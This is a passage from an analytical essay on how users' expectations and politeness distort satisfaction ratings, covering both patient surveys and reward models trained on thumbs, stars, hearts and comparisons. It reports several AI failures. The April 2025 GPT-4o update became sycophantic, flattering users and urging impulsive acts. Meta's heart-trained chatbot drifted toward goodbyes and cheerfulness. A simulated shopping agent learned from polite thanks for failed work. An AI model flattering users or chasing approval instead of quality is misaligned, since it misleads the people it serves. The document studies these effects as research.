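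To test response consistency, researchers need an independent record of people's own care, such as how long each patient waited. If the assumption holds, patients who waited equally long should have the same corrected rating. Geldsetzer and colleagues could not test either assumption with their data. The higher satisfaction in exit interviews in Madagascar is a reason to doubt response consistency, because being near the staff could make patients rate their own visit more generously without affecting how they rate a vignette. Interviewing people at home, as household surveys do, should reduce this problem.

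Vignette equivalence fails if people imagine missing details differently, such as whether the doctor is friendly or brusque. Two vignettes allow a partial test. If groups understand both vignettes the same way and their ratings differ only by a constant, a group that rates one generously should also rate the other generously. In the 18-country survey, Lewis and colleagues found that poorer respondents rated the poor visit more generously than richer respondents did, but not the adequate one. This counts against equivalence, although differences in how the groups used the scale could also explain it.

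The vignettes used by Geldsetzer and colleagues did better. They came from the World Health Surveys, which covered 70 countries between 2002 and 2004, and the researchers cite Rice, Robone and Smith's analysis of those surveys as encouraging evidence for equivalence. But comparing vignettes with each other cannot reveal every failure of equivalence, because a group that overestimates all of them by the same amount will look lenient.

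### Six countries with expectations filtered out

Geldsetzer and colleagues analysed face-to-face interviews from 2007 to 2010 with 23,749 people, mostly aged 50 or over, who had received outpatient care in the past year. Respondents rated seven aspects of their last visit, such as waiting time, respect and cleanliness, on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". They also rated one vignette for each aspect.

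The researchers measured bad care in two ways. The raw measure is the share of patients who rated at least one aspect of their visit "bad" or "very bad". The filtered measure is the share who rated at least one aspect lower than the matching vignette. The table shows both shares, unweighted.

| Country | Raw measure | Filtered measure |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4.3% | 18.7% |
| India | 11.2% | 27.3% |
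| Mexico | 13.9% | 25.5% |
| Russia | 14.5% | 20.7% |
| Ghana | 24.1% | 52.9% |
| South Africa | 30.7% | 26.9% |

South Africa has the worst care by the raw measure, but Ghana has the worst by the filtered measure. About a quarter of Ghanaian patients called some aspect of their care bad, while more than half rated some aspect of it below the vignette. South Africans seem to have been harsher raters, since South Africa is the only country with a lower share on the filtered measure than on the raw one.

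The next table compares the risk of a bad visit between groups in the same country. A value of 2 means that the group named first had twice the risk of the second.

| Groups compared | Raw measure | Filtered measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthiest fifth / poorest fifth | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| College or university / no schooling | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Rural / urban | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Public / private provider | 2.17 | 1.08 |

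Education and living in a rural area made no clear difference on the raw measure, but people without schooling and people in rural areas had worse care on the filtered measure, as one would expect if they rate leniently. The rural figure falls to 1.11 after accounting for wealth, education and other characteristics.

The result for public care is the reverse. Public patients were about twice as likely as private patients to call some aspect of their visit bad, but hardly more likely to rate it below the vignette. Taken at face value, this would mean that public patients are harsher raters, whereas low expectations would make them more lenient.

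But the two measures also differ in how bad a visit has to be to count as bad. If a private patient rates her own wait "good" and the vignette's wait "very good", only the filtered measure counts her visit as bad. Expectations therefore cannot explain all of the changes between the columns.

Random error can also inflate the filtered measure, because one low answer out of seven is enough to classify a visit as bad care. If error alone made people rate their visit below the vignette on 5% of aspects, independently for each aspect, 30% of them would appear to have had bad care. People with little schooling may answer more erratically, which could explain part of the difference by education.

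Geldsetzer and colleagues report the raw measure as responsiveness and the filtered one as quality. They do not treat the raw measure as a mistake, because the World Health Organization considers meeting people's legitimate expectations a goal of a health system. By these definitions, a system can count as responsive because its patients expect little.

### Low expectations and politeness in the same constant

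Ratings of common items and vignettes can reveal how Grace's constant, c − βe, differs from Ruth's, and removing that difference makes their ratings of different clinics comparable. But these ratings can't reveal how much of the difference comes from low expectations and how much from kindness, because either can give Grace the same constant. In the example where she scored every visit 2q − 1, she would also rate every vignette 2q − 1 whichever the cause, so the corrected ratings would be identical.

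A clinic manager who wants to know whether care is poor may not need to know why ratings are high, but someone deciding whether to inform patients about good care or make the survey anonymous does. Researchers could investigate this by randomly assigning patients to rate both their visit and a vignette either near the staff or at home on the same day. If only the visit ratings are higher near the staff, patients are probably being polite to their own nurse. A habit of rating everyone kindly would raise both ratings in both places, so this test could not distinguish it from low expectations.

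## How thumbs, stars and comparisons pass expectations to a reward model

An analyst who knows who gave each rating can estimate how lenient that person is. Developers usually train a reward model without knowing who the raters are, so how much of a rater's expectations ends up in the reward depends on whether the rater gave a thumbs up or down, gave stars, or chose between two replies.

### Thumbs

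Suppose Ruth and Grace use a chatbot and judge the quality of its replies correctly. As in an earlier example, α and β are both 0.5, Ruth expects a 7 and Grace expects a 1, and there is no assimilation or reporting shift. For a reply of quality 4, Ruth's score is 0.5 and Grace's is 3.5. The higher the score, the more likely a thumb up:

P(up) = σ(s)

Here σ is the logistic function that reward models use for comparisons, and s is the score measured from the point at which a person is equally likely to press thumbs up or down. If that point is 0.5 on the old scale, Ruth's s is 0 and Grace's is 3. Each further point of quality adds 1 to both.

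| Quality of the reply | Ruth's chance of a thumb up | Grace's chance of a thumb up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| 6 | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| 7 | 95.3% | 99.8% |

Grace approves of quality-4 replies as often as Ruth approves of quality-7 replies. If the two women write in different languages, the reward model can learn this difference without being given their identities, because the language is part of the conversation. After training on thumbs from many people like them, it will give a quality-4 reply in Grace's language the same reward as a quality-7 reply in Ruth's.

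The topic of a conversation can also reveal the group. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could predict reactions by detecting the use instead of judging the reply. Han and colleagues likewise found more hearts in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where users bonded with the chatbot. Expectations may not explain either pattern, since people could also be more grateful, or get better replies, in some uses than in others.

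### Where a constant in the reward matters

Grace's leniency raises the reward of every reply to her prompt, so it doesn't change which reply scores highest. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a more general result for the usual kind of training, in which the developer rewards the model for high scores and penalises it for drifting from the original model. The best possible model under this rule writes reply y with a probability proportional to

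w(y) × exp(r(y)/τ)

where w(y) is the original model's probability of writing the reply, r(y) is its reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt multiplies all these quantities by the same number. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, they stay as they were.

The constant does matter when a developer compares rewards across prompts. Nie and colleagues had models write several replies to each prompt and kept the best one as a training example if its reward passed a fixed threshold. Their main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators, but if the reward were based on thumbs ratings, poor replies in Grace's language would pass the threshold more easily than equally poor replies in Ruth's.

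Developers also look for prompts with low average rewards to find out what the model does badly. If a group rates leniently, its prompts will seem to need little work. Nie and colleagues found these averages unreliable even when no thumbs ratings were involved. Longer conversations scored lower for reasons unrelated to their difficulty, so picking the prompts with the lowest averages selected role-play and romantic prompts four times too often.

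One way to remove the constant is to compare each reply with others to the same prompt. In GRPO, a common training method that Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, describe, the model writes a group of replies to a prompt, and training uses each reply's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Subtracting the mean removes any leniency that the replies share.

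### Saturation

Subtracting the mean cannot restore differences that were small to begin with. The slope of the logistic function is

P(up) × (1 − P(up))

which is 0.25 when approval is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 95%. A small improvement therefore changes the approval of a group at 95% about a fifth as much. This is saturation. In the table, going from quality 4 to 5 adds 23 points to Ruth's chance of approving and only 3 to Grace's.

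The effect on training can be large. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a 4 or a 5 in either language, the reward is the probability of a thumb up, and τ is 0.1. By the formula above, the trained model will write the better reply 91% of the time in Ruth's language and 57% in Grace's.

Saturation also matters when a reward model pools both groups' ratings of the same replies. If Ruth likes short replies and Grace likes detailed ones, the pooled approval rate will mostly follow Ruth's taste, because a change in the reply is more likely to change her rating.

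GRPO largely cancels saturation by dividing by the standard deviation. If one reply has quality 4 and the other has quality 5, their advantages are −1 and +1 in both languages. But the division also enlarges the reward model's errors. An error of 0.01 is small compared with Ruth's difference of 0.23, but it is a third of Grace's difference of 0.03. Methods that use only the order of the replies, such as Han and colleagues' choice of the best of four, have the same weakness.

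### Rewards on the log-odds scale

A developer can avoid saturation by using the log-odds of approval as the reward instead of the probability. Log-odds undo the logistic function:

log(P(up) / (1 − P(up))) = s = (α + β)q + constant

A one-point improvement now adds α + β to the reward, whatever the user expected. Leniency still adds a constant, but this doesn't affect comparisons between replies to the same prompt.

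*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes a method that trains a language model to tell approved replies from rejected ones, with the log-odds of approval as the reward. The paper also connects thumbs with comparisons by proving that the method's loss is an upper bound on the loss in direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

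Changing the scale does not add information to the ratings, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 4 and a 5 at the 5% significance level, a developer would need about 66 thumbs per reply from users like Ruth and about 570 from users like Grace. Accidental presses make the difference harder to detect. If 4% of presses are random, the difference in log-odds between the two replies shrinks from 1 to 0.95 for users like Ruth and to 0.59 for users like Grace. It shrinks more for users like Grace because they approve of nearly everything, so accidental presses make up much of their disapproval.

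*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) recommends a reward that levels off as replies improve, the logarithm of the probability that a reply is good, so that training gains more from improving a bad reply than a good one. This makes sense if "good" means the same for everyone. But if it means a thumbs-up, going from quality 4 to 5 adds 0.38 to the reward in Ruth's language and 0.03 in Grace's, which is more uneven than if the reward were the probability itself.

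For comparisons, the paper instead defines a good reply as one that beats a chosen reference reply. If a developer chose reference replies of equal quality in every language, the rewards would level off at the same quality for everyone.

### Stars

A star rating gives more detail than a thumb, but it has a maximum. Suppose Ruth and Grace each add a star for each point of quality, but Grace is two stars more lenient.

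| Quality of the reply | Ruth's stars | Grace's stars |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Grace gives five stars to responses of quality 3, 4 and 5, so a reward model can't learn from her ratings which of them is better. Subtracting her average wouldn't help, because it would lower all three ratings equally. Real ratings vary more than this, so Grace might give five stars to a quality-3 response on most days and to a quality-5 response on nearly all days. The share of five-star ratings would then provide the same kind of information as the share of thumbs up, and differences in quality would likewise become harder to detect as the share approached 100%.

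Some training methods need yes-or-no labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, suggest converting star ratings by labelling replies above a threshold desirable and the rest undesirable, and giving extreme ratings more weight. If four stars is enough to count as desirable, a reply of quality 2 qualifies when Grace rates it, but a reply rated by Ruth needs a quality of 4. The weighting would then give more weight to Grace's five-star rating of a quality-3 reply than to Ruth's four-star rating of a quality-4 reply.

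### Comparisons

When one person compares replies A and B to the same prompt, she has the same expectation and the same manners for both. Subtracting her scores gives

s_A − s_B = (α + β)(q_A − q_B)

Both e and c drop out, so the probability that she chooses A depends only on the difference in quality. Ruth and Grace would each choose a reply of quality 5 over one of quality 4 in 73% of comparisons. Assimilation drops out too, because γe is the same for both replies.

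Comparisons therefore have a clear advantage over thumbs and stars, at least if people can see the difference between the replies, but they don't remove the effect of misjudgement. If Grace doesn't know that a reply about blood pressure should ask what medicine she already takes, she may see no difference between a reply that asks and one that doesn't.

#### Losses that count double

The cancellation depends on the score being linear. Suppose people judge replies only by the gap from their expectation, and a shortfall counts twice as much as a surplus. The table shows how three users would value replies of quality 4 and 6.

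| Expectation | Value of the 4 | Value of the 6 | Difference | Chance of choosing the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | +3 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | −2 | +1 | 3 | 95% |
| 7 | −6 | −2 | 4 | 98% |

All three users usually choose the better reply, but the one who expected little does so less reliably. If the reward model can infer the group from the language, it will learn a smaller difference between good and bad replies for people with low expectations, and training will improve the replies they get by less. This depends on whether falling short of expectations counts more than exceeding them, which the Swedish customer data supported and the Hometown replications did not.

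#### A bonus for the familiar reply

People often prefer what they already have or know, a tendency called status-quo bias. If Grace adds 1.5 points to a reply in the style she is used to, a reply in a new style that is one point better still loses by half a point, and she chooses it only 38% of the time. More comparisons from people like her would only reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model.

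Loss aversion can produce such a bonus. Suppose the new reply is 2.5 points better than the familiar one for accuracy and 1.5 points worse for brevity, so it is one point better overall. If Grace judges each feature against the familiar reply and counts losses double, the new reply scores 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and she prefers the familiar one. Unlike a general habit of scoring kindly, this preference helps only one of the two replies, just as the drivers in Bangalore favoured only the interviewer's video.

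The bonus may fade as people get used to the new style. A developer could let them try it for a week before asking them to compare, so that both styles are familiar.

#### Two poor replies

A person choosing between replies with rewards of 2 and 3 picks the better one 73% of the time, the same as with rewards of 8 and 9, so her choice doesn't show that both replies are poor. Ethayarajh and colleagues show formally that rewards that predict identical choices can imply different values for the person, if her reference point is fixed. With a reference point of 5 and the logistic function as the measure of value, the 2 and the 3 are worth 0.05 and 0.12, while the 8 and the 9 are worth 0.95 and 0.98.

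For replies to a single prompt, the model still moves in the right direction, towards the 3. But a developer makes a mistake by assuming that every winning reply is good and every losing reply is bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled replies this way in most of their experiments, marking the preferred reply desirable and the other undesirable, and they call the assumption naive. The model is then trained to imitate a 3 that won its comparison and to avoid an 8 that lost.

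### KTO's reference point

A training method called KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, might seem to solve these problems, because Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on prospect theory and gave it a reference point. KTO trains a language model directly on thumbs or similar labels. Leaving out its scaling factors, it works as follows:

1. For each reply, calculate r, the logarithm of the trained model's probability of writing it divided by the original model's probability. A positive r means that training has made the reply more likely.
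2. Calculate the reference point z₀ from a small batch of examples. Pair each prompt with a reply to a different prompt, average r over these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the average is negative.
3. Give an approved reply the value σ(r − z₀) and a rejected one the value σ(z₀ − r), then adjust the model to raise these values.

Suppose z₀ is 0.2 for a batch in which Ruth and Grace each approved a reply with an r of 1.2. KTO gives both replies a value of σ(1.2 − 0.2) = 0.73, whatever the women expected. Their expectations had already affected the training by influencing which thumb each of them pressed, and KTO does not correct for that.

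In theory, z₀ is the average r of all the replies the model might write, on the assumption that people judge each reply against all the others. Someone who uses only this chatbot might come to expect its typical reply. But r measures how training has changed the model's probabilities, not how good the replies are, and every example in the batch shares the same z₀.

Removing the reference point, z₀, lowered a model's scores by 3.6 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and by 4 points on school mathematics. The feedback in that test was synthetic, so the result does not show that z₀ captures people's expectations.

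By default, KTO weighs approved and rejected examples equally, so it does not copy human loss aversion either. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend changing the weights mainly when one kind of example is much more common.

KTO also reduces the influence of examples whose r is very far from z₀, which may help it ignore mislabelled replies. This could filter out Grace's approval of a poor reply if many stricter users had rejected similar replies, lowering r. It would not help in a language where almost all users are lenient.

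Later methods changed how to calculate the reference point but still took it from the model. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model to one person by treating her past writing as approved and other people's as rejected. Its reference point is midway between the running averages of r for these two sets. This depends on her writing but does not measure what she expected of a reply. *Humanline* adds another part of prospect theory, the tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. It applies one typical pattern to everyone. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues listed how reference points differ between people as an open question.

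### Changing the feedback form

A developer who wants to know how good replies are, as well as which of two is better, has to ask users for more information. Each addition below supplies a different part of it.

#### A "both bad" button

Comparisons could include a button for rejecting both replies. This would restore some information about quality, but the data would again depend on users' expectations, because each user decides what counts as bad. Suppose users press the button when they would have given even the better reply a thumb down. With replies of quality 4 and 5, Ruth would press it 27% of the time and Grace 2% of the time.

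When lenient users press the button, it is strong evidence of a problem, but when they don't, it is only weak evidence that the reply was good. The button is more useful if someone then writes a better reply. Nie and colleagues had annotators do this when both replies broke the instructions for a character, which gave the model a better example to imitate than the less bad of the two.

#### Factual questions

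Users' answers to questions about what a reply did depend less on what they are used to than their ratings do. Nie and colleagues regularly asked annotators whether a reply refused a harmless request and whether it repeated a stock phrase. Ordinary users could answer similar questions, such as whether the reply was in their own language. Nie and colleagues' model sometimes answered Hindi speakers in English, and their reward model was biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts. Someone who has never had a chatbot reply in Hindi might still give the English answer a thumbs up, but she can say which language it was in.

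This works only for faults that the developer has thought of and the user can recognise. Grace cannot report that a reply recommended the wrong dose if she doesn't know the right one, so questions about medical accuracy need an expert.

#### Vignettes

The feedback form could measure leniency directly by occasionally asking users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a fixed prompt and reply. Suppose 1,000 users like Ruth and 1,000 like Grace each rate the same reply, which has quality 2.5. About 18% of Ruth's group would approve (log-odds of −1.5), compared with 82% of Grace's (+1.5). The difference of 3, with a margin of error of about 0.23, is how much more lenient Grace's group is. Subtracting 3 from the log-odds rewards in Grace's language would give a reply of quality 4 the same reward in both languages.

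The vignette should be of middling quality for the groups involved, because the estimate becomes imprecise if nearly everyone in a group approves of it. One vignette per person is enough to correct ratings across a whole language, but far too few to correct an individual user's ratings.

Both assumptions behind vignettes could fail here. Translation may make the reply better in one language than in the other, and people may read it less carefully than replies to their own questions. The developer would also have to repeat the measurement, because if the chatbot improved and Grace's group came to expect more, subtracting the old 3 points would underrate good replies in her language.

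## What happened when AI models were trained on user approval

Meta has tested the effect of using heart reactions from users to help train its chatbot. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the same language model, each with a weight of 0.7 on the helpfulness reward and 0.3 on the safety reward. They set the weight on predicted heart reactions to 0, 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. They randomly assigned users to the versions and counted the heart reactions on at least a million prompts for each.

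| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

With the highest weight, users left 28% more hearts. Because hearts are rare, this was only 280 more per million replies, while replies containing "bye" rose by about 21,000 per million. In the training data, a message with "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often leave one as they finish a conversation. After training on hearts, the model answered one user's greeting with a farewell. At the highest weight, it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

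Goodbyes account for little of the gain in hearts. If replies with "bye" kept their doubled chance of a heart, the extra "bye" replies would add only about 20 hearts per million. Tone changed more visibly, with replies becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Replies also ended with a follow-up question about half as often. The gain in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

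The smaller gain of 9.7% is less certain than the p-value of 0.034 makes it look. The researchers treated every prompt as independent, but they had assigned users rather than individual prompts to groups, and one user's prompts probably resemble each other. The fall in helpfulness is also hard to interpret. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, and they attribute the fall to a limited training budget. When hearts had their highest weight, helpfulness had 54% of the total weight instead of 70%.

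Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw among real users. But the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. A developer could therefore predict approval very accurately and still know little about q.

### When the type of use predicts the thumb

Nie and colleagues tried to predict five signals from users of Meta's character chatbots: hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The predictions for thumbs up and for continuing largely agreed with the reward model that the researchers had trained on annotators' comparisons. They still decided against optimising such predictions directly, for four reasons:

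- Users often skip the thumb when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it only for the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs up come at the end of a chat, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The predictor relies too much on how pleased the user seemed earlier in the conversation.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses, so the predictor can do well by recognising the use.

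Differences between types of use cause the same fault as differences in leniency between groups. Suppose that, whatever the quality of the reply, 90% of reactions to role-play are positive but only 60% of reactions to generated images are, and each use supplies half of the reactions. If we pick one approved and one rejected reply at random, a predictor that recognises only the type of use will rank them correctly 70% of the time, counting each tie as half correct. The arithmetic is the same if the two groups are speakers of Grace's language and speakers of Ruth's.

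Training that compares several replies to the same prompt removes the difference between uses but not the end-of-chat bias, because one reply can end the chat while the others continue it.

Leniency might affect the comparison in a similar way. If Grace's group wrote informally and the chatbot copied their style, the training data would contain many informal replies with high approval. The reward model might then score informal replies higher, even though the approval came from the group's leniency. Ruth would start getting informal replies too, although she had never approved of one. None of the Meta experiments tested for this.

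The usual checks on a reward model may miss the problem. The model trained by Han and colleagues scored the reply with a heart higher in 85% of random pairs where only one reply had a heart. Some of this accuracy could come from recognising the topic, since hearts are more common in some topics than in others.

The researchers also tested whether a model trained on replies labelled one at a time could rank two replies to the same prompt. It did only 3% worse than a model trained on pairs. But they built the data by keeping one reply at random from each pair in a public dataset, so every prompt was equally likely to have an approved reply. The data had no lenient group, so this test could not measure how much harm leniency does.

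Comparisons by trained annotators avoid some of these faults, but a model can also overfit to a reward based on them. The twelfth version of the character chatbot won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor according to a reward model for user conversations, but only 43.7% according to one for internal conversations. In a live test, it lowered users' engagement by 2.9% on Nie and colleagues' measure of depth. The researchers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. They use the predictions of whether users will give a thumbs up or continue the conversation only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies.

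Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement. This is evidence that the method did what the company wanted, but engagement is also a form of approval, and a user who expects little may keep chatting with a mediocre character.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an account of a more serious failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

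The update combined the reward from thumbs with other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its account, OpenAI gives no weights and does not estimate how much of the problem came from the thumbs. The account is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of user feedback than Meta's experiment, in which the versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

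OpenAI's update is stronger evidence about testing than about training. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which replies they prefer and how much they use it. These users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

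If training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has made a fault worse, a test based on the same ratings is unlikely to reveal it, because the training and the test reward the same behaviour. A short test may also favour any change that users enjoy. If users compare the new version with what they are used to, it will exceed their expectations until those expectations rise.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when users' reactions look good.

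### Approval of harmful or unsupported replies

The April update is some evidence that people approve of replies that may harm them, since the early users liked a model that went on to encourage impulsive acts. But OpenAI reports only their overall reaction and doesn't say how they rated the harmful conversations. Many may have liked the warmer tone without ever getting dangerous advice.

Meta found that rewarding hearts could conflict with safety, because users seldom reacted well when the chatbot refused a request, even if it was right to refuse. The reward model therefore sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of the training data, which helped only marginally, and then relied on the separate safety reward. Safety violations still rose from 11.4% to between 12% and 13%. Tripling the weight on hearts did not raise them further, so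 the increase may have come more from devoting a smaller share of training to safety than from the hearts themselves.

People can also be satisfied with a reply that its sources don't support. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. They collected 6,589 ratings from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine and compared them with automatic scores for the same summaries. Four scores for faithfulness to the sources correlated with satisfaction at only 0.03 to 0.08, compared with 0.23 to 0.32 for scores of whether the summary addressed the question.

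Noise in the automatic scores could explain part of this difference. But the difference would also be expected if users can easily see whether a summary addresses their question and rarely check its sources. In that case, p can be well above q for an unsupported summary, even among people with high expectations.

What users did next was a better indicator of their satisfaction. A method that also used their clicks, reading times and later searches predicted satisfaction with a correlation of 0.46. But these actions need interpretation. Wang and colleagues point out that someone who reads a search result for a long time may have found the summary inadequate, or the summary may have made her curious about something else.

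### Thanks for work that failed

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model learns every night from users' reactions to its work that day. The users were simulated, so each reaction could be compared with the true outcome. In most of the experiments, a small language model had to find and buy products in an imitation online shop, and a program used the user's reactions to choose which attempts the model should learn from.

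When the true outcome determined what counted as success, the model's score on new shopping tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week. When one version of the program counted polite thanks as success, two of five runs reached 55 and 57, while the other three fell to 3 or below. In each of those three, the model's first night of training included one to three failed attempts for which a user had politely thanked it, and the model then mostly stopped buying anything.

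Kongsilp's next version first asks whether the user has given a clear verdict at all. The table shows how it treats some typical reactions.

| Reaction | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | Full lesson |
| "Ok, that works" | Lesson at half weight |
| "I guess that'll do" | Nothing |
| Silence | Nothing |
| "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" | Nothing |

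On recorded reactions, the new version misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the old one. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of five runs were at 53 to 60 after two weeks but had dropped to between 9 and 22 by day 60. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when learning was based on the true outcome. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few attempts to learn from caused the decline.

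In a second setting, the model worked in customer service, and the simulated customers could not see whether it had made the changes they asked for. The program correctly recognized their thanks, but the model had failed the task in 80% of the conversations the program selected for training. After this training, the larger of the two models completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training on the true outcome also lowered its score, to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

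The shoppers knew that the purchase had failed but were being polite, which is a reporting shift (c). The customers were sincere but did not know what had happened, so p was higher than q. Treating vague reactions as unclear helps with the shoppers' politeness but cannot help with the customers' lack of knowledge.

It would help little with low expectations either. If Grace is used to chatbots that never find the right product, she may say "perfect" about a poor match and mean it. The program would then learn from her answer at full weight. Settling is different, because "I guess that'll do" suggests she had hoped for more.

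### Complaints and follow-up messages

A user's complaint can include what was wrong with a reply, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating leaves out. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 cases from real English-language chats in which a user had corrected, questioned or rephrased something after a reply. They had a large and a small language model revise the reply, both with and without the user's feedback. Another model judged whether the revision had fixed the problem.

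Feedback raised the share of fixed replies from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. For cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, the researchers then asked the judging model which revision was better. It preferred the fixed one in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer who replaced users with this judge would often discard the correction the user had asked for.

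The figures from real chats are rough, because people who checked a sample of the judgements about whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with the judging model (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For replies that the researchers had damaged on purpose, kappa was 0.81. Feedback still helped with those replies, raising the share of problems fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

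Expectations still affect training when a model learns from complaints instead of ratings. If no one has ever asked Grace what medicine she takes, she will not complain that a reply about blood pressure failed to ask, but Ruth will. Grace's low expectations would then appear as missing complaints instead of high scores, which may be harder for a developer to notice.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, also used follow-up messages. They selected 12,000 cases in nine languages from 4.8 million exchanges and had a language model extract 34,876 "expectations" from what users wrote next. GPT-4o then scored how well new replies from six models from 2025 or earlier met these expectations. GPT-4o itself did best, averaging 2.72 out of 5.

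In that study, an expectation is something the user wanted and the original reply had failed to provide. This differs from e, because someone can want a detailed answer but predict a vague one. Counting only unmet wants also makes the test hard, because it leaves out everything the first reply got right. The low score shows that models struggle to guess what people have left unsaid, but not that users were disappointed overall. The data also exclude people who had expected a poor reply and gave up after one message. Li and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's scores after checking 283 of them against human ratings and finding good agreement.

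### Who leaves feedback

Han and colleagues count every reply without a heart as a 0, so a satisfied user who never leaves hearts looks the same as a dissatisfied one. If speakers of some language rarely use hearts, the reward model will learn to give replies in that language low scores, regardless of how good the replies were or what the speakers expected. Kongsilp's program, by contrast, learns only when users give feedback.

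When approval is rare, as with hearts, lenient users also have more influence than stricter ones. The reverse is true of common signals such as thumbs-up, because lenient users already give them to most replies and their rate has little room to rise. Suppose Ruth leaves a heart on 0.1% of replies and Grace, who is more lenient by 3 on the log-odds scale, leaves one on 2.0%. If replies improve enough to add 1 to the log-odds, Ruth's rate rises by 0.17 percentage points and Grace's by 3.2. A reward model trained on their pooled hearts will mostly reflect Grace's taste.

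The people who leave feedback also change over time, because unhappy users can stop using the service. At Meta, users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, so users who gave more hearts may already have liked chatbots. Either way, people who are easier to please probably supply more of the later ratings.

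Asking for ratings is one way to reach quieter users. Wang and colleagues put a questionnaire below the AI-written summary and collected only about 1.2 ratings per user, so a few enthusiasts could not dominate the data. People still chose whether to answer, but a developer could compare those who answered with those who ignored the request, using actions recorded for both groups, such as whether they searched again.

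### Missing evidence on expectations

None of these studies measured both what users expected before a reply and, independently, how good the reply was. Wang and colleagues came close, with a rating and several quality scores for each summary, but they did not record expectations. Kongsilp knew the true outcomes, but his simulated users had no history with other services. The experiment that oversold a language model to some users changed their expectations, but it used the same model throughout, so it cannot show how expectations and quality combine.

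The companies' accounts also lack evidence about groups of users. Han and colleagues break down hearts by use, but not by language, country, income or experience with AI. Nie and colleagues balanced their training data by region and language, but they describe differences in approval only between uses. They used new training examples to reduce the share of English answers to Hindi speakers from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult cases. They did not publish how often Hindi speakers gave those English answers a thumbs up, which would have been direct evidence of whether people approve of a fault they are used to.

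Withdrawing a model that people have got used to could also provide evidence of whether they judge replies against their expectations. The replies return to their old quality, but for a time people still expect the quality of the newer model. If expectations affect ratings, approval should fall below its level before the newer model and then recover. This situation arose briefly for ChatGPT users after the April 2025 rollback, although most had used the new version for only a few days and may have been glad to lose it. OpenAI's account doesn't include approval rates from before the update or after the rollback.

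## Where effort goes when a system maximizes satisfaction

Organisations also use ratings to decide where to put limited staff, money or computing power. A company that wants as many thumbs up as possible will spend any extra effort on the people it is most likely to win over, and who those people are depends partly on what they expect.

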